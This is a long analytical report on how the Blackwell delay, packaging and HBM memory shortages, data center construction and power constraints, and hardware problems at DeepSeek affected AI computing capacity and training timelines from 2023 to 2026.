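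Epoch AI estimates wafer supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from advanced wafers by an assumed price, about $20,000 each for 3 nm. Its wafer counts for 2025 are 4 to 13 percent higher than those of SemiAnalysis. It estimates the size of the memory market from one supplier's sales and market share, so if a company sells $2 billion of HBM and has a fifth of the market, the market is $10 billion. For packaging, it draws straight lines between analysts' estimates of year-end capacity. This would hide a bad quarter at TSMC, such as one spent converting lines for Blackwell. The demand estimates start from the sales figures, so they can't be used to check those figures independently.

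#### Packaging in 2023 and 2024

Packaging was the first serious shortage. In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company could meet only about 80 percent of customer demand for CoWoS packaging. In July, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, had told investors that TSMC would roughly double its CoWoS capacity and that the shortage should ease toward the end of 2024.

TSMC exceeded its target. Analysts estimate that its packaging capacity rose about 2.6 times, from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000 to 40,000 a year later. But demand grew even faster, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) places the worst of the shortage in late 2024 and early 2025, when Wei had expected relief. Wei hoped to double capacity again in 2025. Packaging became less scarce as capacity grew by a factor of about 1.9 that year, according to the same estimates.

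The shortage affects how much computing power was lost to the Blackwell delay. A Blackwell package, with its two dies, takes up roughly twice as much of a packaging wafer as a Hopper package and has two and a half times the computing power. At equal yields, a packaging line that switches from Hopper to Blackwell therefore produces only about a quarter more computing power. If Blackwell's yield is less than about 80 percent of Hopper's, the line produces less than it did before.

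The packaging used for those 142,000 extra Hopper GPUs would have made about 71,000 Blackwells, equivalent to 180,000 H100s. That puts the loss at under 40,000 H100-equivalents instead of 130,000. Before Nvidia fixed the mask, the loss may well have been zero. Nvidia was also fortunate that Hopper used the older CoWoS-S lines, because TSMC had not yet converted most of them. In late 2024, the delay probably hurt customers more financially than in computing power.

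US export policy had an effect of similar size. Nvidia sold 274,000 H20s in the third quarter of 2024. The H20 is a Hopper chip that Nvidia slowed down to sell in China, and it counts as 0.15 of an H100. If Nvidia had packaged the same number of H100s instead, the quarter's total would have been about 233,000 H100-equivalents higher.

#### Memory from 2025

Memory became the scarcer input during 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI described all three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as effectively sold out and expected the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and equipment at SK hynix, the largest supplier. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Memory's share of their component spending rose from 52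 percent at the start of 2024 to 63 percent by the end of 2025.

In a memory shortage, the computing power lost through substitution depends on how much memory each chip needs per unit of computing power. The table uses peak 8-bit speeds, with Rubin's speed taken from Nvidia's current specifications.

| Chip | Memory (GB) | H100-equivalents | Memory per H100-equivalent (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 1.0 | 80 |
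| H200 | 141 | 1.0 | 141 |
| B200 | 192 | 2.5 | 76 |
| B300 | 288 | 2.5 | 114 |
| Rubin | 288 | 8.8 | 33 |

A customer who took H200s because the B200 was late used nearly twice as much memory for the same computing power. A delay to Rubin would have been worse, because Rubin delivers about three and a half times the B300's peak speed for the same amount of memory. Its advantage is smaller on the many tasks that depend on memory bandwidth, which is only 2.4 times the B300's. Still, more B300s could have made up for only part of a Rubin shortage.

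Rubin and the B300 also use incompatible memory, HBM4 for Rubin and HBM3E for the B300. Memory makers decide months ahead how much of each to produce. If Rubin is delayed after they have switched lines to HBM4, the finished stacks sit unused until the GPU is ready, and Nvidia can't build more B300s until the suppliers switch back.

Old chips can also use up memory that new ones need. At the end of 2025, Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock, probably meant for China. They contain enough memory for about 340,000 B300s, equivalent to nearly 870,000 H100s. That is almost a fifth of the computing power the whole industry delivered in the last quarter of 2025. This is an upper limit on the loss, because Nvidia may have built many of the H200s before it could have made that many B300s.

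Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, worth 2 million H100-equivalents, twice as much computing power as in the second quarter. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports a matching rise in revenue, with Broadcom's AI chip sales up 221 percent from a year earlier. So TPU supply grew very quickly while Nvidia was between generations. But Broadcom and Nvidia both depend on TSMC's packaging and the same three memory makers. HBM was sold out, so some of those TPUs probably used memory that Nvidia would otherwise have bought.

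### A steady trend can include a delay

If Blackwell had been on time and Nvidia had delivered everything from the fourth quarter of 2024 onward one quarter earlier, world deliveries would have been 1.74 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2024 instead of 1.33 million, and 2.41 million in the fourth instead of 1.95 million. By the end of the year, customers would have had an extra 870,000 H100-equivalents, or 13 percent of all the capacity that Epoch AI counts since the start of 2022. A trend line through those numbers would be higher than the real one but just as steady.

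Nvidia couldn't have done quite that, because TSMC hadn't yet built enough packaging capacity. Epoch AI estimates that about 18 percent less packaging was available for chips delivered in the third quarter than for those delivered in the fourth. Scaling down Nvidia's earlier deliveries in this way for both quarters reduces the gain to about 180,000 H100-equivalents in each. The total, 360,000, is around 5 percent of the stock at the end of 2024.

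This estimate is rough, but it is more informative than the absence of a dip. A loss of 180,000 is 14 percent of the third quarter's deliveries, which might have been noticeable if anyone had known the right trend beforehand. Nobody could have known it, because growth had already slowed from 110 percent a quarter in early 2023 to 24 percent a year later. Fitting a trend afterward doesn't solve this, because the data already include the effect of the delay.

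The loss also quickly becomes a smaller share of the world's stock of AI computing power, which Epoch AI estimates tripled in 2025. Even if Nvidia never made up the missing 360,000, they would be less than 2 percent of the stock a year later. That growth would have done little to help a developer who needed the chips in January 2025.

World totals also don't show which companies were short of chips. Google's share of deliveries rose from 13 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 21 percent a year later, but most of those TPUs were for its own use, so they didn't help a company that had planned a cluster of NVL72 racks. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have fallen behind over the period as a whole. Annual figures can still hide a shortage in a single quarter, and some of the chips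 Nvidia has delivered may sit unused until a data center is ready for them.

Counting only peak speed also misses some losses. Epoch AI's separate index of capacity for running AI agents takes memory and the links between chips into account as well. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that this capacity had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. A late chip that mainly improves memory or networking could therefore set back capacity for running models by more than the delivery totals suggest.

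The wait for Rubin raises the same problem for forecasts made in 2026. In October, Epoch AI estimated that quarterly deliveries had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. It found some evidence of a further slowdown, but this wasn't statistically significant and might reflect a lull between generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July. Nvidia seems to have sold nearly 160,000 Rubin GPUs in the following quarter, equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s. A forecaster who extended the trend from July would have mistaken at least part of a gap between products for a lasting slowdown.

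## Construction records: when buildings and power set the date

A delivered chip adds nothing to a developer's computing power until it sits in a finished building with electricity and cooling. At a single site:

start date = latest of (chips delivered, building finished, power connected)

Suppose a developer expects chips in March, power in May and the building in June. The site starts in June, even if the chips are three months late. If they are five months late, it starts in August, two months behind schedule. The scarcest input also limits how many GPUs the site can run. A site with 50,000 GPUs, room for 40,000 and power for 30,000 can run only 30,000.

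When the dates are uncertain, the rule makes delays more likely. Chip makers met 70 percent of the promised dates in the record of 20 accelerators. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) puts the figure for data centers due within the next four quarters at about 72 percent. If chip and data center delays were independent, a developer who needed both would get both on schedule about half the time. They aren't fully independent, because a late change to a rack can force a change to the building.

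### How long a building takes

Epoch AI tracks construction through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It dates the start of construction from visible land clearing or building work, or from local permits. It counts a site as operating once there is evidence of electrical load, or of a finished building with cooling and power equipment. By default, it allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. Companies define "operational" differently, so dates for different sites aren't strictly comparable.

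Build times vary. In Epoch AI's table of the largest sites, Google's Kansas City East had no capacity in October 2024 and was due to get its first in August 2026, 22 months later. The same interval is about 13 months at Goodnight, another Google site, and under eight at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. These figures are rough because the date of a site's first entry isn't always when work began. Goldman Sachs gives 18 to 24 months as typical once a developer has permits. That is longer than it takes to manufacture the chips, so developers have to commit to a building well before they know whether its chips will be on time.

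Even with these delays, the capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, reaching about 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026. But this trend follows whichever site is largest, so when one is late, another takes the lead. The developer waiting for the late site is worse off. At this growth rate, if a site opens six months late, its capacity relative to the largest site is only 55 percent of what it would have been on time.

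### Three estimates for 2026

Sightline Climate (2026), a market research firm, estimated in March that 30 to 50 percent of the large data center capacity due worldwide that year was unlikely to come online by the end of it. At least 16 gigawatts (GW) was due, across roughly 140 projects. About 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW had only been announced. Sightline put typical construction times at 12 to 18 months. At that pace all 11 GW would be late, which is more than two thirds of the total. Sightline's estimate was lower, so it evidently expected some developers to build faster than usual or to be further along than its records showed.

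Latitude Media reports that 26 percent of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, and that Sightline had counted only nine cancellations. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reports that Sightline still expected 2026 to beat the record set in 2025.

The second estimate came from SynMax, which sells analysis of satellite images. On April 16 the Financial Times used SynMax's data to report that almost 40 percent of US projects due in 2026 were at risk of falling behind. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* explains that falling behind meant missing the deadline by more than three months.

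One example was a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that Oracle is developing for OpenAI. All 1.4 GW was due in the second half of 2026, but images from early April showed six cleared plots and signs of construction on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle both said their projects were on schedule.

SemiAnalysis replied to such reports in June with *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026). The firm wrote that over six months its year-end forecast had changed by only about 1 percent for data centers that the largest cloud companies build for themselves in North America, and by less than 5 percent for colocation, where one company builds and another rents the space.

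### Half of what?

The estimates start from very different totals.

| Estimate | Capacity due in 2026 | Under construction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, worldwide (March) | 16 GW | 5 GW | 31% |
| Sightline, US only (April) | 12 GW | 5 GW | 42% |
| Jefferies, US (June) | 24 GW | 12 GW | 50% |

Jefferies, an investment bank, counted twice as much US capacity as Sightline, both for capacity due and for capacity under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that Sightline's US figures were the source for a Bloomberg article, and The Register published the Jefferies figures.

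Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline mostly tracks large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed, and misses many that are already being built. By their count, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction.

They also give examples of announcements that a careful forecaster would have excluded. Data City, a 5 GW campus in Texas, was supposed to open its first 300 megawatts (MW) in 2026, but satellite images show no work at the site. The developer of Cloudburst, another Texas project, promised 50 MW in 2026, but some public estimates assumed it would deliver the full 1,200 MW that year.

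Both sides can be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose developers have 6 GW of projects with equipment ordered and construction under way, and another 6 GW that they have only announced. If 95 percent of the first group's capacity and 5 percent of the second's open on time, developers deliver 6 of the 12 GW on schedule. Someone who counts every project finds that half the capacity is late, while someone who counts only the projects under construction finds that 5 percent is late.

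SemiAnalysis sells the forecast it is defending and advertises it repeatedly in the article. Its main evidence is also weaker than it seems, because a forecast can stay nearly the same and still be wrong. Delays at some sites may have canceled out faster work at others. SemiAnalysis calls its forecast of CoreWeave's power capacity at the end of 2026 successful because it matched the company's own guidance, but that guidance is also a prediction. The 1 percent figure covers the most experienced builders, while OpenAI depends heavily on sites that other companies build, where the revisions were larger.

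Its rivals also have products to sell. Sightline renamed itself Currence in June and launched a data center service. Zou and Taylor promoted the service in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* with the claim that roughly half of announced US capacity will never be built. Patrizio (2026) reports in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that in July the company was still giving the same figures of 16 GW and 5 GW.

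### How the predictions have turned out

Nobody can score the forecasts for the end of 2026 until the year is over, but there are results up to June 30. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* takes a list of 168 US projects from September 2025, with 11 GW due by that date. Only 5.5 GW of it arrived on time. But about 10 GW came online in total, because 5.3 GW came from projects that weren't yet on the list. (The two parts add up to nearly 11 GW, and SynMax doesn't explain the difference.)

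Half of the listed capacity was late, but the total that opened was within about 10 percent of the listed total because projects missing from the list also opened. Most of these unlisted projects must already have been under construction in September 2025 to open by June.

That supports both SynMax's warning about individual projects and SemiAnalysis's view that the total was holding up. It doesn't confirm either company's figure for 2026, because the list covers a different period and SynMax was evaluating its own product.

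SynMax was most reliable when a schedule looked physically impossible. Twelve projects, totaling 2.2 GW, had official dates earlier than SynMax thought possible, and all but one, a 30 MW site, missed them.

Shackelford also looks late. The whole campus was due in the second half of 2026, but in mid-2026 Epoch AI expected the first capacity there in January 2027.

Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports record construction in the first half of 2026 and a vacancy rate of just 1.4 percent in the main US markets, so there was little spare space for a developer whose own building was late. But by late September, shortages of skilled workers and equipment, along with local opposition, were threatening even projects backed by large technology companies, according to Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*.

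Power can cause much longer delays than chips do. In June Oracle told investors that a New Mexico campus for OpenAI would be ready in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect it to be ready in 2029, because the site depends on a new gas pipeline that federal regulators have put through a full review. If they are right, a chip due in 2027 could be a year late without delaying that site.

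### Announced chips and ordered chips

Chip announcements have the same denominator problem. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a data center project past its riskiest stage once it has at least two of three things: land, a source of power and permits. They also look for orders of equipment with long lead times. For a chip, the equivalents would be working samples, qualified memory and reserved packaging capacity. In July 2026, a forecaster who added Nvidia's current Rubin rack and the Kyber rack to one total for 2027 was mixing a product nearly ready for delivery with one that had only been announced.

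The share of chips that are late is also a poor measure of the total shortfall, because deliveries of other chips can keep growing, as they did during the Blackwell delay.

### Denton

Core Scientific, a bitcoin mining company, is converting its site in Denton, Texas, into an AI data center. Its customer is CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power and planned to lease the site to OpenAI. In late 2024 Core Scientific said it would start delivering capacity to CoreWeave, across all its sites, by the end of June 2025.

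The company changed the schedule in February 2025. In the *Earnings call transcript* (2025), chief executive Adam Sullivan gave a new target of about 250 MW across all sites by the end of 2025 and 590 MW by early 2027. Sullivan blamed the project's size and complexity, especially an extra 70 MW at Denton, which had caused permitting problems. Asked about the permits, Sullivan also mentioned "a pretty major design adjustment" at one site.

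Sullivan described this as a way to improve efficiency and GPU performance, and didn't name a chip in that answer. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the redesign of Nvidia's GB200 was among the stated reasons for the delay, and that other companies renting out AI computing power had the same trouble. The timing fits, since Nvidia was reportedly still asking suppliers to change the rack in November 2024, when Denton's conversion began. The building's pipes and power lines have to suit the rack, so the engineers may have had to redraw the plans when Nvidia changed the rack.

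Rain and wind then kept contractors from pouring concrete for about 60 days in the summer of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025). The completion date slipped by several months. GMT8 Press' *CoreWeave AI data center project delayed, computing power delivery capacity blocked* (2025) adds that revised design drawings contributed to the delay. SemiAnalysis also suspects that a transformer exploded.

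In November CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told CNBC that there had been one delay "at a singular data center", then corrected himself to say it was at a single data center provider. CNBC's *CoreWeave CEO responds to data center delays as stock plunges* reports that the interviewer listed delayed Core Scientific sites in Texas, Oklahoma and North Carolina.

Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* gives the capacity at each stage.

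| Date | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 8 MW | 8,000 |
| December 2025 | 67 MW | 65,000 |
| March 2026 | 131 MW | 126,000 |
| July 2026 | 262 MW | 253,000 |

Core Scientific started delivering before the end of June 2025, but with only 8 MW at Denton. In early 2026 CoreWeave was paying for roughly 200 MW across all the sites, short of the 250 MW promised for 2025. Rallies' *Core Scientific Energizes 350 MW Capacity, Sees 200 MW Billing* reports that Core Scientific still expected to deliver all 590 MW by early 2027.

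Some of the finished space may also have lacked working GPUs. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026) relays a January report that CoreWeave had brought more than 16,000 GPUs online at Denton. If all were Blackwells, they would equal about 40,000 H100s, or about 60 percent of what Epoch AI estimates the site could run at the end of December.

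Nvidia was delivering GB200 racks in large numbers by the spring of 2025, more than a year before the last of Denton's seven buildings opened. Construction therefore set the date, even if a chip problem had helped to delay it. Nobody has published how much of the delay came from the GB200, the permits, the weather or the equipment. A forecaster who added Blackwell's three-month delay to Denton's construction delay would count the same months twice, because contractors were still working on the site while Nvidia was fixing the racks.

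If all seven buildings had opened at the end of 2025, Denton would have had up to 188,000 more H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. That would have been about 1 percent of the world's stock, but 40 percent of the capacity of the largest AI data center at the time. CoreWeave may have installed some of the waiting GPUs elsewhere, in which case the world lost less capacity than OpenAI did.

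## Training-run histories: which models were held up

The first leading model trained on a new Nvidia chip has usually come out a little over a year after the chip first shipped. Blackwell fits that pattern, and no developer has publicly blamed a late model on Blackwell's delay. The best-reported case of hardware holding up a training run was at the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, where the chips had arrived but didn't work well enough. The same year, a GPU shortage at OpenAI delayed part of the release of a finished model by about a week.

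### From first shipment to first model

In this table, a leading model is one of the ten largest by training computation when it came out. The cluster column gives the first public record of at least 2,000 of the chips working as one machine. Google uses its TPUs before it rents them out, so the second column gives the dates they were announced.

| Chip | First shipment | First large cluster | First leading model known | Chip to cluster, months | Chip to model, months |
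|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | Jun 2020 | Megatron-Turing NLG, Oct 2021 | 1 | 17 |
| H100 | Oct 2022 | Jun 2023 | Inflection-2, Nov 2023 | 8 | 13 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | Nov 2024 | Jun 2025 | GPT-5.2, Dec 2025 | 7 | 13 |
| TPU v4 | May 2021 | Jun 2021 | PaLM, Apr 2022 | 1 | 11 |
| TPU Trillium | May 2024 | by Dec 2024 | Gemini 2.0, Dec 2024 | at most 7 | 7 |

The A100's lag falls to 12 months if HyperCLOVA counts as a leading model. The Korean company Naver announced HyperCLOVA in May 2021, having trained it on about 1,000 A100s. Ironwood, Google's newest TPU in the launch record, has no row because Google says it trained Gemini 3 on TPUs but doesn't name the generation.

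Blackwell took no longer than the H100 to get from first shipment to first model, despite the trouble with its racks. The wait for the first model, measured from the end of the quarter in which each chip was promised, was 14 months for the H100 and 17 for Blackwell. This difference is consistent with Blackwell's late launch delaying the first Blackwell-trained model by the same amount, but two chips are too few to establish that. GPT-5.2 is also weak evidence, because OpenAI trained it partly on Hopper chips and might have released it in December anyway.

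Reliability problems delayed training on GB200 NVL72 racks even after the racks had shipped. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported on August 20, 2025, nine months after the first Blackwell shipments, that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the racks. The software was immature, and the copper connections between GPUs stayed unreliable even after long testing. Developers were still finishing their largest runs on H100s, H200s and TPUs. Patel and Nishball nevertheless judged the ramp-up only slightly slower than in earlier generations.

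By September, xAI (now SpaceXAI) was running about 30,000 GB200s and roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s at its Colossus site in Memphis, according to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025). At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, the GB200s supplied a little over a quarter of the site's computing power.

Companies can deploy a refreshed chip faster. In October 2025, three months after the B300 first shipped, Microsoft had a cluster of more than 4,600 of them working for OpenAI (Buck, *Microsoft Azure Unveils World's First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI*). But Microsoft built the cluster mainly to run models, which is less demanding than a long training run.

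OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the clearest example of a model from a very large Blackwell cluster. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) dates the release to April 23, 2026, 17 months after Blackwell first shipped. According to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company trained the model on GB200 systems in Abilene, Texas. Nvidia says that it worked with OpenAI to bring up the first 100,000-GPU cluster of GB200 racks, and that GPT-5.5 came from that cluster.

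Even here the timing is vague. *GPT 6*, an online log of statements about OpenAI's models, quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying on March 12 that a model was training "right now on the first site in Abilene". If he meant GPT-5.5, it was still training six weeks before its release. The log's author guessed that he meant GPT-6.

"Trained on" is also vague about which stage of training used the chips. A model first goes through pretraining, the long stage in which it learns from a huge body of text, and then post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. Nvidia doesn't break the work down by stage even for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI trained entirely on GB200 racks. If OpenAI built the model on an older pretrained one, it may have used those racks only for the later stages.

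### How long a chip stays in use

A delayed chip matters less if developers can keep training leading models on its predecessors. Epoch AI studied this using 149 frontier models and the 14 chip designs used to train them. For each design, it measured the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

The analysis excluded any design that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers might use it again. Five designs at least as new as Nvidia's V100 remained. Their frontier lives ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years, with a median of 3.9. The median for seven older designs was only 2.6 years, but developers had trained an average of just two frontier models on each of them, compared with nine on each newer design.

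The 3.9 years could be slightly too long, because developers publish models weeks or months after training them. It is more likely too short, because the exclusion removes chips that are still going. OpenAI was using Hopper chips for GPT-5.2 more than three years after the first H100s shipped. Missing data add some uncertainty, since Epoch AI could identify the training chip for only 64 of 88 frontier models. It judged that nine of the other 24 could affect the result. (It doesn't explain how the 88 relate to the 149.)

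A one-quarter delay is about 6 percent of a chip generation's 3.9-year life. If Nvidia releases a generation every year and each stays in use for about four years, a developer whose new chips are late can still choose among three or four older generations that others are using for frontier models, so the delay rarely leaves the developer unable to train at all.

A late chip can still leave the developer with a smaller model. The study records when developers last used a chip, but not how many they needed. A model can also be among the ten largest without being close to the best, and the last frontier model trained on an old chip may well come from a company that is catching up. The leading companies probably lose more from a late chip than the median suggests.

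### Waiting, starting or training longer

A developer whose new chips are late can train the model on old chips, wait for the new ones, or start on old chips and move the run when the new ones arrive. The best choice depends on how much faster the new chips are and how late they will be.

Suppose a run would take 180 days on the old chips, and the same number of new ones, three times as fast, are due on day 60. Three is the speedup that Nvidia reports for GB200 racks over Hopper on the largest model in a standard training benchmark. A developer that waits finishes on day 120. One that starts at once and moves the run finishes earlier:

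finishing day = arrival day + (180 − arrival day) ÷ 3

A developer that starts on the old chips and moves its run to the new ones finishes on day 100 if they arrive on time. If the new chips are 91 days late and arrive on day 151, that developer finishes on day 161, and one that waits for them finishes on day 211. The delay sets the first developer back 61 days and the second 91. Staying on the old chips throughout takes 180 days regardless of when the new ones arrive, so it is a sensible choice for a developer that distrusts the schedule.

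Moving a run to new chips is harder than the formula implies, because the chips may need different software and a different division of the work. New chips also take time to reach full speed. Patel and Nishball found that better software alone raised utilization from 34 to 54 percent during 2024 on 128 H100s training a copy of GPT-3. The H100 had been shipping for more than a year by then.

They also estimate that a GB200 costs about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100. If it starts out three times as fast, it stops being cheaper per unit of work once failures and immature software cut its speed by nearly half. That was a real possibility in summer 2025, and it gave developers a reason to stay on Hopper even when they had Blackwell racks.

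Large sites also receive chips in stages. Epoch AI lists a SemiAnalysis estimate that Abilene would get 100,000 GB200s, then 200,000 GB300s, then 400,000 Rubins. Under such a plan, a late Rubin would postpone the third stage while OpenAI kept training on the chips from the first two.

#### When a longer run stops paying

The developer's other option is to let the old chips run for longer. Epoch AI estimates that this stops paying at about nine months. Its argument assumes that a developer has a fixed date for finishing the model and uses the same hardware and algorithms throughout the run. Starting later leaves less time, but the developer gets better chips and better methods. If these improve at a continuous rate *g*, then a run of length *L* that ends on a fixed date *D* yields:

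effective compute ∝ L × e^(g × (D − L))

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about 3-fold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.35-fold, for a combined 4.05-fold. The natural logarithm of 4.05 gives g = 1.4, so the best length is 1/1.4 of a year, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates gives a range from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

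Improving algorithms account for most of the limit on how long a training run should last. If chips stopped improving, the best length would rise only to 10.9 months, so a one-quarter chip delay hardly changes it. The limit matters more as runs get longer. Epoch AI finds that frontier training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach nine months around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from 2025 to 2029. A developer with a three-month run can double its length to make up for missing chips, but one that already trains for eight months can't gain much by extending its run.

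Developers haven't behaved as the model assumes. When researchers checked it against 95 training runs in 2023, they found that the average run used a GPU about two and a half years out of date. Longer runs delivered more computation per dollar, but the longest lasted six months, well short of the theoretical limit, presumably because developers wanted to release something.

The formula also assumes smooth improvement, which is unrealistic. Chips arrive in jumps a year or more apart, so delaying a run by a month usually gets the developer no better chips unless a new one is about to ship. Epoch AI doesn't expect the jumps to change its conclusion much, and thinks developers can add new chips mid-run. Nine months is still a plausible upper limit, but it is a poor guide to what a developer will do when its chips are three months late.

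### The cases on record

The table lists the models that hardware most plausibly delayed. "Documented" means the developer itself described the problem, "reported" means the account comes from the press, and "inferred" means the only evidence is dates and chip counts.

| Model | What was held up | Hardware cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, Feb 2025 | start of training | too few GPUs until Colossus opened | inferred |
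| GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | release to some subscribers | too few GPUs to run it | documented |
| DeepSeek R2, due May 2025 | training, and so release | failed training on Huawei chips | reported |
| DeepSeek V4, Apr 2026 | release | months of software work for Huawei chips | reported |
| DeepSeek V4, Apr 2026 | speed of service after release | too few new Huawei systems | documented |

None of the five is known to have been waiting for an Nvidia chip that missed its launch date.

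#### Grok 3

xAI needed a much larger cluster for Grok 3 than it had used before. R&D World reports that it trained Grok 2 on about 8,000 GPUs. Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, came online over the Labor Day weekend of 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and Musk said that the whole project had taken 122 days. Lockwood, whose notes on the cluster draw on Nvidia's account, gives only 19 days from the arrival of the first rack to the start of training.

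Junge, in *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, dates the end of Grok 3's pretraining to early January 2025. Musk said it took ten times as much computation as Grok 2. Tom's Hardware, in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, inferred from the timing that xAI had used Colossus.

If pretraining kept all 100,000 GPUs busy for those four months, the same work on 8,000 equally fast GPUs would have taken more than four years, which is far too long for a training run. So xAI almost certainly couldn't have trained Grok 3 without Colossus or something like it. But the H100 had been shipping for almost two years when Colossus opened. xAI was waiting for money, a building and a very large order of chips, so a different launch date for the H100 would probably have made little difference.

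Grok 3 was also late: Musk had predicted it for the end of 2024, and xAI released it in mid-February 2025. Pretraining ran into January, but xAI hasn't said why, so blaming the hardware for those last weeks would be a guess.

#### GPT-4.5

OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 when it announced the model on February 27, 2025. Altman wrote that the company had wanted to release it to Plus and Pro subscribers at the same time, but had grown a lot and was "out of GPUs" (TechPowerUp, 2025). He promised to add tens of thousands of GPUs the following week and then extend the release to the cheaper Plus tier. Plus subscribers started getting the model on March 5, six days after the announcement.

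This is good evidence that the release was rationed, since it comes from the developer and includes dates, but it is not evidence that a training run was delayed. TechSpot (2025) reports that users had seen slow responses from an older model, GPT-4o, in the preceding weeks, which supports the claim that OpenAI was short of capacity.

It is less clear whether Blackwell's delay contributed. Nvidia wasn't yet delivering Blackwell racks in large numbers, and OpenAI might have had more computing capacity if it had been. But Altman blamed growth in demand, and a model he called "giant" and "expensive" would have strained most GPU fleets.

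#### DeepSeek and Huawei's Ascend chips

After the R1 model made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, Chinese authorities encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend processors, according to *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025), a Financial Times report with three sources. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training, but kept the Ascends for inference (running the finished model).

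The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* adds that DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers on site, and that the launch was delayed from May. Olcott and Wu attribute the delay mainly to the chips, but also to slow data labeling.

Two months earlier, TechNode (2025) had relayed a different explanation from The Information, which reported that US export restrictions had left DeepSeek short of Nvidia's H20 chips and that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, wasn't satisfied with R2's performance. Both accounts could be true, since a company short of Nvidia chips has more reason to try Huawei's. But dissatisfaction with a model isn't a hardware problem, and both accounts rest on anonymous sources. The delay in training R2 is well reported, but how much of it was due to hardware is unknown.

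Developers hesitate to substitute Huawei chips for Nvidia's partly because Huawei's lag further behind in training than in raw speed. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the raw speed of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT but delivers eight to ten times as much in training, because the Ascends lose more time to communication and failures. On those estimates, 50,000 Ascends would need about 49 days to pretrain a model the size of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, while 50,000 GB300s would need about five. A forecaster who converts the Ascends into H100-equivalents by peak speed would therefore overestimate a Chinese developer's training capacity by up to a factor of two.

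The problems weren't permanent. In June 2026 Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible, though the model falls short of the leading ones.

DeepSeek released a preview of its next flagship model, V4, in April 2026. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026) reports a claim that V4 was late because DeepSeek spent months reworking its software for Ascend chips. The claim comes from a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, which had an interest in presenting the delay as a strategic choice.

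Adapting the software for Huawei's chips may have delayed only V4's release. Cunningham points out that nobody outside DeepSeek has established which chips it used to pretrain the model. AFP's *Waiting for DeepSeek* mentions reports, which Nvidia called far-fetched, that DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwells. If DeepSeek did pretrain V4 on Nvidia chips, it could already have had a trained model while its engineers adapted the software.

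The shortage after the release is better documented. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek warned V4's throughput would be limited until Huawei's Ascend 950PR systems shipped at scale in the second half of the year. If Huawei had shipped them late, the shortage would have lasted longer, but the model would not have been delayed.

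### What secrecy hides

Outsiders can't measure how long a late chip delayed a model unless they know when the developer had planned to start training and on which chips. Developers don't publish those plans, and they often don't name the chips even afterward.

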